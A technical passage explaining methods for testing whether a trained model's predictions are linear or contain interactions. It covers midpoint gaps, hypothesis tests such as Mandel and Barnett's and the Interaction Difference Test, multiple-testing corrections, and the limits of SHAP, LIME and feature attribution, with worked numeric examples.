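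The midpoint check stays closer to realistic inputs than the three-point test does. The sum of two standard normal inputs has a standard deviation of 1.41, while their midpoint has one of 0.71. A midpoint also always lies within the convex hull of the data and tends to preserve correlations. The midpoint of a one-room flat of 30 square metres and a five-room flat of 150 is a plausible three-room flat of 90. But the midpoint of a one-room and a two-room flat has 1.5 rooms, and the midpoint between two clusters of cases may resemble neither. For categories such as the type of heating, both cases in a pair need the same value, so the check can't detect interactions with that input.

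### The linearity measure in Alibi

The Python library Alibi includes a similar calculation for the area around one case. Seldon's *LinearityMeasure*, a page of the library's documentation, describes two versions. The pairwise version pairs the case with each of several nearby points. For each pair, it compares the prediction at the weighted average of the two inputs with the weighted average of their predictions, and it then averages the absolute differences across pairs. With equal weights, this is the average absolute midpoint gap. The global version compares the prediction at the average of all the nearby points with the average of their predictions.

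The pairwise version is safer for detecting interactions. With many equally weighted points, the global version gives the variance of x2 plus the covariance of x1 and x3 in the three-input example. If x1 and x3 vary independently around the case, their covariance is zero and the global version misses their interaction. The pairwise version uses absolute values, which prevent this cancellation.

The user can draw nearby points from a grid or take the case's nearest neighbours in the training data. Using neighbours keeps the sampled points realistic but requires access to the training data. Like second differences, the gaps depend on the distances between the points, so gaps from neighbourhoods of different sizes aren't comparable.

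For classifiers, the measure uses the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Seldon warns that the result can differ from the nonlinearity of the model's internal scores. For example, a logistic regression has linear log-odds, but the measure can still find a gap. If the log-odds are 0 for one case and 4 for another, the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.02, with an average of −0.36. At the midpoint, the log-odds are 2 and the log-probability is −0.13, which leaves a gap of 0.23. Linearity in log-odds can be tested by subtracting the log-probability of one class from that of the other before calculating the gap.

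Neither Alibi's measure nor the other tests identify which input causes a departure from linearity or whether the departure comes from curvature or interaction. In the worked example of the midpoint check, curvature contributes −1 to the gap and the interaction contributes 0.5, but the investigator sees only the total of −0.5. Calculating second and mixed differences for the pairs with the largest gaps can separate curvature from interaction.

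## Significance tests for nonlinear effects

Statisticians usually look for nonlinearity with a significance test, which starts from a null hypothesis such as "the prediction is linear in floor area". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, and researchers commonly reject the hypothesis when this probability is below 5%. This works well when chance affects the results, as in a survey or a clinical trial. A trained model that always gives the same prediction for the same input has no such randomness, so a p-value for its nonlinearity needs careful interpretation.

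### What a p-value means for a fixed model

When an investigator tests a fixed model, the only randomness comes from which cases are sampled, so with enough queries any nonzero average curvature becomes statistically significant. Suppose a rent model's second differences, for steps of 10 square metres, average 0.10 euros across a city's flats, with a standard deviation of 5 euros. In a sample of 100 flats, the average has a standard error of 0.5 euros, so the test will probably not detect the curvature. In a sample of 40,000 flats, the standard error is 0.025 euros, and an average of 0.10 euros has a p-value of about 0.00006, even though the model is the same and a curvature of 10 cents is too small to matter.

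If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single second difference too large to be rounding error disproves exact linearity, so the investigator doesn't need a p-value. A language model whose answers vary adds real randomness, but its average answer is still a fixed function of the input, and enough repetitions will reveal any curvature in it.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, similarly point out that changing any input of a typical neural network changes its prediction, if only in the last decimal places, so the null hypothesis that an input has no effect is always false. They instead replace the input with random values that are plausible given the other inputs, and test whether the original prediction is unusually high compared with the predictions for the altered versions. If 2 of 99 altered versions have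 a prediction at least as high as the original, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, test whether an input contributes to a model's accuracy. Neither method tests the shape of an input's effect.

A test of exact linearity is more informative when the random variation it accounts for comes from the training data. It can then help show whether the real relationship is nonlinear, or whether the same training procedure would have produced an equally curved model from data with a linear relationship. For a model already in use, it is better to test whether the departure from linearity exceeds a tolerance.

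### Testing against a tolerance

A confidence interval is enough for this. For example, the earlier tolerance for the rent model allows at most 5% of flats to depart from a straight line by more than 20 euros. The investigator draws 400 flats at random, measures each flat's largest distance from the line, and counts the flats where that distance exceeds 20 euros.

| Flats above 20 euros | 95% confidence interval for the share in the city | Conclusion |
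|---|---|---|
| 8 of 400 | 1% to 4% | Within the 5% limit |
| 15 of 400 | 2% to 6% | Inconclusive |
| 40 of 400 | 7% to 13% | Above the 5% limit |

A test of exact linearity would reject the model in all three rows. With the tolerance, the investigator can also conclude that the model passes. If the true share is 5% or more, the chance that the whole interval falls below 5% is at most 2.5%. More queries make the interval narrower and help settle the inconclusive case. If 150 of 4,000 flats exceed 20 euros, the same share as 15 of 400, the interval runs from 3.2% to 4.4%, and the model passes.

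A p-value above 5% in an ordinary test doesn't support linearity in the same way, since the sample may have been too small to detect the curvature. The bootstrap comparison of slopes described earlier for ALE curves avoids this mistake because it also checks whether a whole interval lies within the tolerance.

### Retraining on data with a linear effect

*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, by Francesca Mandel and Ian Barnett, describes a test for the situation where chance comes from the training data. Its null hypothesis is that the network's slope in the tested input xj is the same for every case. It works as follows:

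1. Train a network on the data and calculate the slope of its prediction in xj for every case.
2. Subtract the average slope and fit a smooth curve to the deviations. The test statistic is the average of the curve's squared coefficients, which is close to zero if the deviations show no pattern.
3. Fit a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a sum of smooth curves, to the real outcomes. Force the curve for xj to be a straight line.
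4. Shuffle the GAM's errors among the cases and add them to its predictions. This gives a new set of outcomes in which xj has a linear effect and the other inputs keep their curves.
5. Train a new network on these outcomes and calculate its test statistic in the same way.
6. Repeat the last two steps several hundred times. The p-value is the share of new networks whose statistic is at least as large as the original network's.

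The retrained networks show how much curvature the training procedure produces when the true effect is linear. A flexible network usually fits some of the noise in its data, so its slopes vary a little even then. If the original network's slopes vary no more than those of the retrained networks, the test result is not significant. The original network's predictions may still be curved in xj, so a high p-value is no reason to treat them as linear.

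Mandel and Barnett simulated 300 datasets of 500 cases with five independent standard normal inputs. The outcome was the sum of five effects, each multiplied by 0.2 or −0.2, plus noise. They tested every input at the 5% level with 500 shuffles, which meant retraining about 750,000 networks. The middle column below shows the variance of each effect that the best straight line leaves unexplained.

| Effect on the outcome | Nonlinear variance | Share of datasets in which the test found nonlinearity |
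|---|---|---|
| −0.2·x1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2·x2² | 0.080 | 1.00 |
| −0.2·x3³ | 0.240 | 1.00 |
| 0.2·sin(2·x4) | 0.017 | 0.86 |
| −0.2·\|x5\| | 0.015 | 0.94 |

The false alarm rate for the linear effect was 5%, as intended, although with only 300 datasets the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Mandel and Barnett attribute the lower detection rate for the sine to the difficulty of fitting a wave. The sine effect's small size probably matters too, since its nonlinear part has only about a fifth of the variance of the quadratic's. They also point out that a straight line approximates the cubic effect fairly well, but the line leaves 40% of that effect's variance unexplained. This remainder is larger than the total variance of any other effect in the table, so the perfect detection rate for the cubic is less impressive than it looks.

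None of the simulated effects was an interaction, and the test handles interactions less well. It can miss them if the smooth curve in the second step is a function of xj. In the three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, the slope in x1 is 2 + x3, so the deviations from the average slope equal x3. When the inputs are independent, these deviations average zero at every value of x1, so the curve is flat. If x1 and x3 are correlated, the interaction could instead appear as curvature in x1, as it can in ALE curves.

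A GAM also leaves out interactions unless the investigator adds them. Mandel and Barnett recommend adding known interactions only between inputs not being tested, so that the tested input's effect stays easy to interpret. If the tested input interacts with another, that part of the outcome counts as noise in the GAM, and the shuffling scatters it among the cases. The retrained networks then learn from noisier data than the original network did, which may make real curvature harder to detect.

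Mandel and Barnett's separate test for any association shuffles the values of the input itself, retrains the network and compares the average squared slopes. Squared slopes can't cancel, so this test can detect inputs like x3 in the three-input example. However, shuffling an input breaks its correlation with the others. In simulations with an irrelevant input, the false alarm rate was 5% when the inputs were independent, 9% when their correlations averaged 0.13 and 32% when they averaged 0.60. The test for nonlinearity avoids this problem because it leaves the inputs in place, but its simulation used only independent inputs.

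### Concussion and Parkinson's disease

Mandel and Barnett applied both tests to the records of 544 teenagers, some of whom had concussion. One network predicted how many of 22 symptoms a teenager reported, and another predicted the total score on a separate symptom questionnaire.

| Input | Predicted score | p-value for nonlinearity | p-value for association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | Number of symptoms | <0.001 | <0.001 |
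| Emotional symptoms | Number of symptoms | 0.912 | <0.001 |
| Word memory | Number of symptoms | 0.298 | 0.702 |
| Age | Number of symptoms | 0.350 | 0.428 |
| Headache | Total score | 0.642 | <0.001 |
| Dizziness | Total score | 0.158 | <0.001 |
| Speed of pupil constriction | Total score | 0.442 | 0.100 |
| Time for pupil to widen again | Total score | 0.600 | 0.442 |

This example is a useful check on the test because the shapes of some effects were known in advance. Headache and dizziness are two of the items added up to give the total score, so their effects should be linear, and the test found no evidence against that. The effect of the number of symptoms should be curved, because the number can't exceed 22 while severity can keep rising as each symptom gets worse.

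The p-values below 0.001 are probably slightly too low. All the others are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that the researchers used 500 shuffles, as in their simulations. If none of the 500 retrained networks matched the original, adding one to both the number of matches and the number of shuffles, as Burns and colleagues do, gives a p-value of 1/501, or about 0.002, which doesn't change the conclusions.

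The second application used the genomes of 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The network used summaries of five genes, along with age and sex, to predict who had the disease. The association test found evidence of an association for SNCA and PLXNA4, two of the three genes that earlier research had linked to Parkinson's, and none for the two comparison genes. A linear model and a GAM led to the same conclusions. The researchers didn't test these effects for nonlinearity, so the results don't show their shape.

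An outsider usually can't run the test for nonlinearity on somebody else's model, because the test involves retraining, which requires the training data, the real outcomes and the training procedure. The test also requires the model's slopes, but anyone with query access can approximate these by making small changes to the inputs. An investigator who has the data but not the procedure can run the test with their own network, but the result then describes the data and that network, not the model in question. The test is also unsuitable for decision trees, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere, and Mandel and Barnett acknowledge that retraining limits its use for very large networks.

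### The Interaction Difference Test

Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, propose a test for interactions that needs only predictions and works for any type of model. To test whether xj interacts with any other input, they compare the model f with a version g from which they have removed those interactions:

g(x) = (partial dependence on all the other inputs together) + (partial dependence on xj)

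The null hypothesis is that f and g differ only by a constant. The test statistic is based on the variance of f minus the variance of g. For x1 in the three-input example, the partial dependence on the other inputs is x2², and the partial dependence on x1 is 2·x1 + 1. Their sum, g, has a variance of 6, compared with 7 for f, and the difference of 1 is the variance of x1·x3. For x2, g equals f up to a constant, so the difference is 0.

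To get a p-value, Welchowski and Edelmann use the fact that the difference in variances equals the covariance between f + g and f − g. For each case, they calculate these two numbers, subtract each one's mean and multiply the results. They then divide the average product by its standard error and compare the ratio with a standard normal distribution, so a ratio beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For x1 in the three-input example, the products have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 8, so detecting the interaction with 80% probability takes about 500 cases.

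Unlike the usual significance test for Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, this method doesn't require training new models, but it can still take many queries. With 500 cases, computing both partial dependences takes 250,000 predictions, because it combines each case's xj with the other inputs of every case.

Welchowski and Edelmann first tried the method on linear regressions with five inputs and between 100 and 300 cases. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, even when the correlation between inputs was 0.75. When inputs were uncorrelated or weakly correlated, 200 cases or fewer were enough to detect real interactions about 80% of the time, but stronger correlation lowered the detection rate. They then trained random forests on data simulated to resemble 1,000 credit applications. With independent inputs, the false alarm rate was again near 5%, and detecting interactions 80% of the time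 took 200 to 300 cases. With dependent inputs, it took 250 to 400, and the false alarm rate rose slightly above 5% in larger samples when they tested two or three inputs together.

The proof that the false alarm rate is correct assumes that the training set grows faster than the set of cases used for the test, which is a serious restriction for someone with unlimited queries. A flexible model trained on noisy data almost always contains small interactions that are absent from the real relationship. Suppose the last term of the three-input example were 0.05·x1·x3, which contributes only 0.04% of the variance. The ratio would be about 0.2 with 1,000 cases, 2.1 with 100,000 and 6.7 with a million. A significant result would correctly indicate an interaction in f, but the investigator couldn't conclude that the real relationship contains one. If a model has no interaction, f − g is constant and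 the ratio is 0/0.

Correlated inputs can also hide a strong interaction from this test. Consider

f = x1·x3 − 0.3125·(x1² + x3²)

where x1 and x3 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. Removing the interaction leaves −0.3125·(x1² + x3²), up to a constant. Both functions have a variance of 0.49, because the variance that x1·x3 adds is exactly offset by its negative covariance with the squares. The test statistic is therefore zero on average, however many cases the investigator uses.

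With query access, measuring the interaction directly is simpler. The investigator draws two cases at random, swaps their values of xj and queries the model on all four cases, the two originals and the two swapped ones. If xj doesn't interact with any other input, the sum of the predictions is the same before and after the swap. In the three-input example, swapping x1 between cases a and b changes the sum by (a1 − b1)·(a3 − b3), up to its sign. The investigator can then count the pairs whose sum changes by more than the tolerance and calculate a confidence interval for their share, as in the rent example. Like partial dependence, swapping can create unrealistic inputs, so the investigator may need to leave out some pairs.

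Welchowski and Edelmann also offer a version of their test that uses real outcomes to check whether the interactions make predictions more accurate. They applied both versions to boosted trees that predict Boston house prices. With the original test, they found evidence of interactions in the model as a whole (p = 0.011). Testing the 13 inputs one at a time at the 5% level, they found that six took part in interactions, including the number of rooms, the tax rate and air pollution. Together, the interactions of these six inputs reduced the squared prediction error by about 5%. The p-value for this reduction was 0.016, and it concerns actual house prices as well as the model, because the test uses real outcomes.

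### Additive structure in random forests

*Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (Mentch and Hooker, 2014) tests for interactions using the variation between the trees in a forest. Each tree is trained on a different random subsample of the training data. If the subsamples are suitably chosen, the forest's average prediction is approximately normally distributed across possible training sets, and the individual trees provide an estimate of its variance.

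The test uses predictions at points on a grid. In the simplest case, the grid has two values of x1 and two of x3, and the forest is additive at these four points if their mixed difference is zero. A mixed difference of 6 with a standard error of 2 is three standard errors from zero, which would be unlikely if the true mixed difference were zero. With a larger grid, which covers more of the input space, the test checks all departures from additivity together.

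Larger grids make the errors harder to estimate. A grid with ten values for each of three inputs has 1,000 points, whose predictions have 500,500 distinct variances and covariances. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) explains that estimates of so many quantities become unstable, and that Mentch and Hooker stabilise them with random projections, which replace the predictions with a smaller number of random weighted sums. Mentch and Hooker report that the test still has high power when the grid has far more points than the training set has cases.

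This p-value describes what forests trained on similar data would have in common, so it is useful to a scientist who wants to learn about the data from a forest. The test needs the individual trees, which makes it less useful to an outsider who can see only the forest's average predictions.

### Tests that use only the data

Some tests fit a new model directly to the outcomes instead of examining an existing one. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) models the outcomes as a sum of smooth curves for single inputs, smooth surfaces for pairs of inputs, and noise. It represents the curves and surfaces with Gaussian processes, which can fit smooth functions without a formula chosen in advance. To test an input, the paper gives all the terms that contain it a common variance and tests whether that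 variance is zero. To test an interaction between two inputs, it does the same with the surface for that pair.

In the simulated data, noise made up half of the variance in the outcome, and each setting was repeated 2,000 times. The false alarm rate was set at 10%, not the more common 5%, so the detection rates below aren't directly comparable with those of the other tests.

| What the test looks for | True effect | False alarms, 100 cases | Power, 100 cases | Power, 300 cases |
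|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect of x1 | Cosine | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.970 |
| Any effect of x1 | Sine | 0.102 | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Any effect of x1 | Interaction with x2 only | 0.110 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| Interaction of x1 and x2 | Interaction | 0.104 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Any interaction between two inputs | Interaction | 0.127 | 0.478 | 0.989 |

The cosine is symmetric over the range of x1, so its correlation with x1 is zero. An ordinary linear regression detected it in only 12% of the samples of 100 cases and 10% of the samples of 300, about as often as it gave false alarms. Searching for any interaction is much harder with 100 cases than testing the right pair, because the test has to allow for every possible pair. Limiting the model to pairs helps when the data have many inputs, but the model then can't represent an interaction that exists only among three inputs together.

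Rejecting the null hypothesis in the first three rows doesn't show that an effect is nonlinear, because a linear effect would also violate the null. Comparing the result with that of a linear regression can be misleading. Wiecha and colleagues studied metals in well water and obesity in 1,693 areas of North Carolina. The 11 metals were jointly associated with obesity in their test (p = 0.001) but not in a linear model (p = 0.717). They suggest that the linear model missed the association because it could not fit the strongly nonlinear effects of income and other demographic variables. The difference between the two p-values is therefore weak evidence that the metals themselves have nonlinear effects.

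An investigator could run these tests on a model's predictions instead of real outcomes. But the predictions contain no noise, so the p-values would have the same problem as in any other test of exact linearity in a fixed model.

### Testing many inputs at once

Testing more inputs makes false alarms more likely. If a model has 20 inputs, all with linear effects, and an investigator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Testing all 190 pairs for interactions would produce 9.5 false alarms on average. Welchowski and Edelmann's 13 tests on the Boston data would produce 0.65 false alarms on average if there were no interactions, so their six significant results are probably not all false alarms, but one of them easily could be.

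The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% level, a p-value has to be at most 0.0025 to count as significant. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported results. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05·1/20, the next with 0.05·2/20, and so on. They find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and report it and all the smaller ones. Burns and colleagues use this procedure, which is valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. For any other kind of dependence, they point to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which with 20 tests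 divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0005, 0.004, 0.006, 0.011 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1.

| Correction | Number of results reported |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |

In the well-water study, Wiecha and colleagues report arsenic (p = 0.02) and lead (p = 0.05) as significant, but neither remains so after correction for testing 11 metals. Both p-values are above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0045, and neither metal passes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The joint test of all 11 metals is a single test, so its p-value of 0.001 needs no correction for the number of metals. The evidence is therefore stronger for an association between obesity and the metals as a group than for an association between obesity and any particular metal.

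Corrections for multiple testing also make tests based on shuffling require more computation. If the investigator adds one to both counts, the smallest possible p-value with K shuffles is 1/(K + 1), so a threshold of 0.0025 requires at least 399 shuffles. For 20 inputs, Mandel and Barnett's test would then require training about 8,000 networks.

For a fixed model, the investigator can apply the Bonferroni correction to the confidence intervals instead. With 20 inputs, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%, which makes it about 1.5 times as wide as a 95% interval. Restoring the original width takes about 2.4 times as many queries. The investigator needs this correction to report which inputs exceed the tolerance, but not to claim that all 20 are within it, because that claim requires every interval to fall within the tolerance. If even one input exceeds the tolerance, the chance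 that its own 95% interval falls within it is at most about 2.5%, and the chance that all 20 intervals do can't be higher.

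## How these checks compare with feature attribution and surrogate explanations

People who want to explain a black box usually try SHAP or LIME before they consider a check for linearity. Both methods describe a single prediction with one number per input. A SHAP value is an input's share of the prediction, but it is easily misread as the effect of changing that input. LIME does return slopes, but they depend on how wide an area around the case it covers.

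### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players:

1. Start with the average prediction over the reference distribution.
2. Set one input to its value in the case, average the prediction over the other inputs, and credit the change to that input.
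3. Set the remaining inputs to the case's values one at a time, and credit each change in the same way.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs and average each input's credits.

In the three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, the prediction at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 is 4 and the average prediction is 1, so the credits add up to 3. Setting x2 to 1 never changes the average prediction, because x2² already averages 1. Setting x1 to 1 adds 2 if x3 still varies and 3 if x3 is already 1. Setting x3 to 1 adds nothing if x1 still varies and 1 if x1 is already 1.

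| Input | SHAP value | SHAP value at (1, 1, 1) | Slope at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2·x1 + x1·x3/2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| x2 | x2² − 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x3 | x1·x3/2 | 0.5 | 1 |

x2 gets no credit here, although raising it from 1 to 2 would add 3 to the prediction. At x2 = −2 the credit is +3, but raising x2 would lower the prediction. Over the whole population, the credit for x2 has the same sign as the slope in exactly half the cases, which is as often as a coin flip would. The interaction x1·x3 is split equally between its two inputs, so nobody can tell from the three credits that the model contains one.

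In a linear model, an input's credit is its slope times its distance from the average, so dividing the credit by that distance gives the slope. At x2 = 2, the same calculation gives 3/2 = 1.5, but the slope there is 4.

The credits also depend on the reference distribution. The credit for x2 = 1 is 1 if the only reference case has x2 = 0, but −3 if that case has x2 = 2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate study in which the choice of reference changed the explanation of a network's global temperature prediction. With a reference of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. Slopes and second differences don't need a reference of this kind.

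SHAP reveals shape much better when the investigator computes it for many cases and plots each input's credits against its values. For x2, every point lies on the parabola x2² − 1. For x1, the points follow a line with slope 2 on average but scatter vertically around it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 at x1 = 1 and 1 at x1 = 2. This scatter suggests interaction. The plot for x3 is flat on average, with the same growing scatter, so it shows that x3 affects the predictions, which partial dependence misses entirely.

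What the scatter means depends on the version of SHAP. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an interventional version, which averages the remaining inputs over the whole population, from an observational one, which averages only over cases that share the values already set. The interventional version is more common in practice. In an additive model it gives each input its own curve minus the curve's average, so any scatter beyond estimation error comes from interaction. The observational version can produce scatter even in a linear model. For example, if f = x1, and x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, the observational credits are x1 − 0.4·x2 for x1 and 0.4·x2 for x2, even though the model ignores x2.

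When inputs are correlated, bends are harder to interpret than scatter, even with interventional SHAP. For f = x1·x3 with correlation r, the average credit for x1 is r·(x1² − 1)/2, which is also the centred ALE curve, so it has the same misleading bend. If a SHAP plot has both scatter and a bend, ICE curves can show whether the model is curved.

### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a small linear surrogate around one case, in contrast to the global linear surrogates described earlier:

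1. Draw random inputs and record the model's predictions for them.
2. Give each one a weight that falls with its distance from the case.
3. Fit a linear regression with these weights and report its coefficients.

Suppose the random inputs come from the whole population of the three-input example and the weight is exp(−d²/(2w²)), where d is the distance and w is the kernel width. More samples lie on the side of the case nearer the population average, so the weighted sample for x2 centres on x2/(1 + w²) instead of on x2. The best line through x2² has a slope of twice that centre, so LIME returns 2·x2/(1 + w²). By the same reasoning, it returns 2 + x3/(1 + w²) for x1 and x1/(1 + w²) for x3. For the case (1, 1, 1), the results with a very large sample are:

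| Kernel width w | x1 | x2 | x3 | R² of the weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.94 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| True slopes | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

LIME's coefficients are close to the model's slopes at the case being explained when the kernel is narrow. If the kernel width is unlimited, LIME becomes the global linear surrogate, with the same linearity score of 0.57. For both methods, a low R² is the only warning that the small coefficients for x2 and x3 are misleading.

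Narrowing the kernel reduces the effective sample size. At w = 0.25, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 10 equally weighted ones, because most are too far from the case to get much weight, and the problem gets worse with every added input. Drawing the samples directly around the case avoids both this loss and the shifted centre. By default, LIME's software also sorts continuous inputs into bins, so the coefficients represent differences between bins rather than slopes.

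An investigator can separate curvature from interaction by running LIME on many cases with a narrow kernel. In the example, the coefficient of x2 changes with x2, which is curvature, and the coefficient of x1 changes with x3, which is interaction. But this takes many more queries than measuring each slope directly, which takes two.

Scholbeck and colleagues make a similar point when they compare LIME with forward marginal effects, which are the changes in a prediction when inputs change by a chosen step. LIME users have to choose a distance measure, a kernel width and often a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, all of which affect the result, whereas forward marginal effects require only a choice of inputs and step size. They accept that the step size matters just as much, but argue that its meaning is clearer, since ten more years of age is easier to understand than a different kernel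 width. They also note that repeated runs of LIME on the same case can give different explanations, while a forward marginal effect is always the same for a fixed model.

Strong nonlinearity can make either method misleading. Scholbeck and colleagues offer their non-linearity measure as the safeguard for forward marginal effects, and they consider LIME's R² a questionable counterpart because it measures the fit to an uncertain random sample. That objection seems too strong, because a large enough sample makes the R² stable, and in the table above it correctly falls as the line fits worse. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method and includes no experiment, but its main point about extra settings is sound.

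### The impossibility theorems

The mismatch between SHAP values and slopes in the three-input example is not a peculiarity of that function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole class of attribution methods can't reliably show how a prediction responds to a change in an input. The class consists of methods with two properties:

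- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference distribution.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution is what it would be for its own function alone. Despite the name, the functions can be curved.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the model's output with respect to an input along a straight path from a reference case to the case in question, then multiplies that average by the change in the input.

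The theorems assume that the reference distribution includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the investigator is asking about. They also assume that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight pieces outside it, as neural networks are. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour near the case and that number as its attribution.

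Models with a single input are enough to see why. Suppose the case has x = 3 and the only reference case has x = 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to be f(3) − f(0). Each of the following models consists of at most two straight pieces:

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Attribution | Effect of raising x from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
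| Peak at 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Valley at 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | −4 | +2 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but raising x moves their predictions in opposite directions. The first and third behave identically around x = 3, but their attributions have opposite signs.

The main theorem follows from such pairs. If a rule uses only the attribution to tell rising models from falling ones, its worst-case rate of correctly detecting falling models can't be higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms for rising ones. In the worst case, then, the rule does no better than a coin flip.

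This is a worst-case result, and trained models may be easier cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is a standard normal variable. Under a condition on the reference distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, let n = 2, and suppose that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75 over the reference distribution. The attribution is then 0.25·a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4, while the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The signs disagree for 31% of models. Always guessing that the slope is negative, without using the attribution, would also be wrong for 31% of models.

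The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, with 20 test cases per dataset. The two tasks were to determine whether raising an input raises the prediction and whether the prediction is unusually sensitive to that input. The correct answers came from moving one input at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

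The experiment on the direction of the effect may underestimate SHAP, because its rule was based only on whether the attribution exceeded a threshold. Even in a linear model with a positive slope, an input below its average gets a negative attribution, so this rule would often fail. A user who also considered where the input lies relative to its average would do better. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule for a given case.

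The theorems don't apply to models known to be linear, where SHAP values are enough to recover the slopes. An investigator can't use this to test for linearity, though, because a single SHAP value reliably indicates a slope only when the model is already known to be linear.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question, then querying the model to answer it. In the table above, one extra query at x = 4 distinguishes the straight line from the peak. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that random queries near a case can detect whether the model's output responds to an input. The test gives no false alarms, and its chance of missing a response shrinks with every query. The proof requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the response could be confined to a range too narrow for the queries to find.

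The number of queries needed rises quickly when many inputs can change together. By one calculation, about 20,000 queries are enough to find out, with a success rate above 90%, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark. Questions about linearity often need fewer queries because they concern particular comparisons. A second difference takes three queries and a mixed difference takes four.

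Later work mostly extends the theorems instead of disputing them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes crediting groups of inputs together, calls the result by Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising because it concerns models with many linear pieces. That is unfair, since the counterexamples need only a couple of linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. The paper also claims a bleaker result, that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. Grouping inputs does address a real weakness, because a group containing both x1 and x3 would be credited with the whole of x1·x3.

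*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if two inputs are closely correlated and equally important, then for every model in which one ranks above the other, there is an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Using conditional averages in SHAP doesn't remove the problem. It matters less for checking the shape of one fixed model than for using a ranking to learn about the world.

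In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the reference and the method of altering inputs. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions.

### When a single explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues define when an explanation of a single prediction is informative to someone who already knows that prediction and what type of function the model is. The explanation rules out some functions of that type. It is informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group, meaning that the group is less able to fit random labels.

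For linear functions, a gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole function. But even tiny wiggles can make the gradient uninformative. The function 3x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line 3x, but its slope varies between −7 and 13. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for functions that may contain such wiggles, and for differentiable functions in general. Gradients become informative if both their size and their rate of change are limited.

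SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees that can be arbitrarily deep, even when the model is a sum of separate trees for each input. They are informative if the trees' depth has a known limit.

The proposed remedy is closely related to a check for linearity. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative if it is guaranteed to change only slowly within a stated distance of the case, which means the model is nearly linear there. An investigator can look for violations with second and mixed differences, but a limited number of queries can't provide the guarantee.

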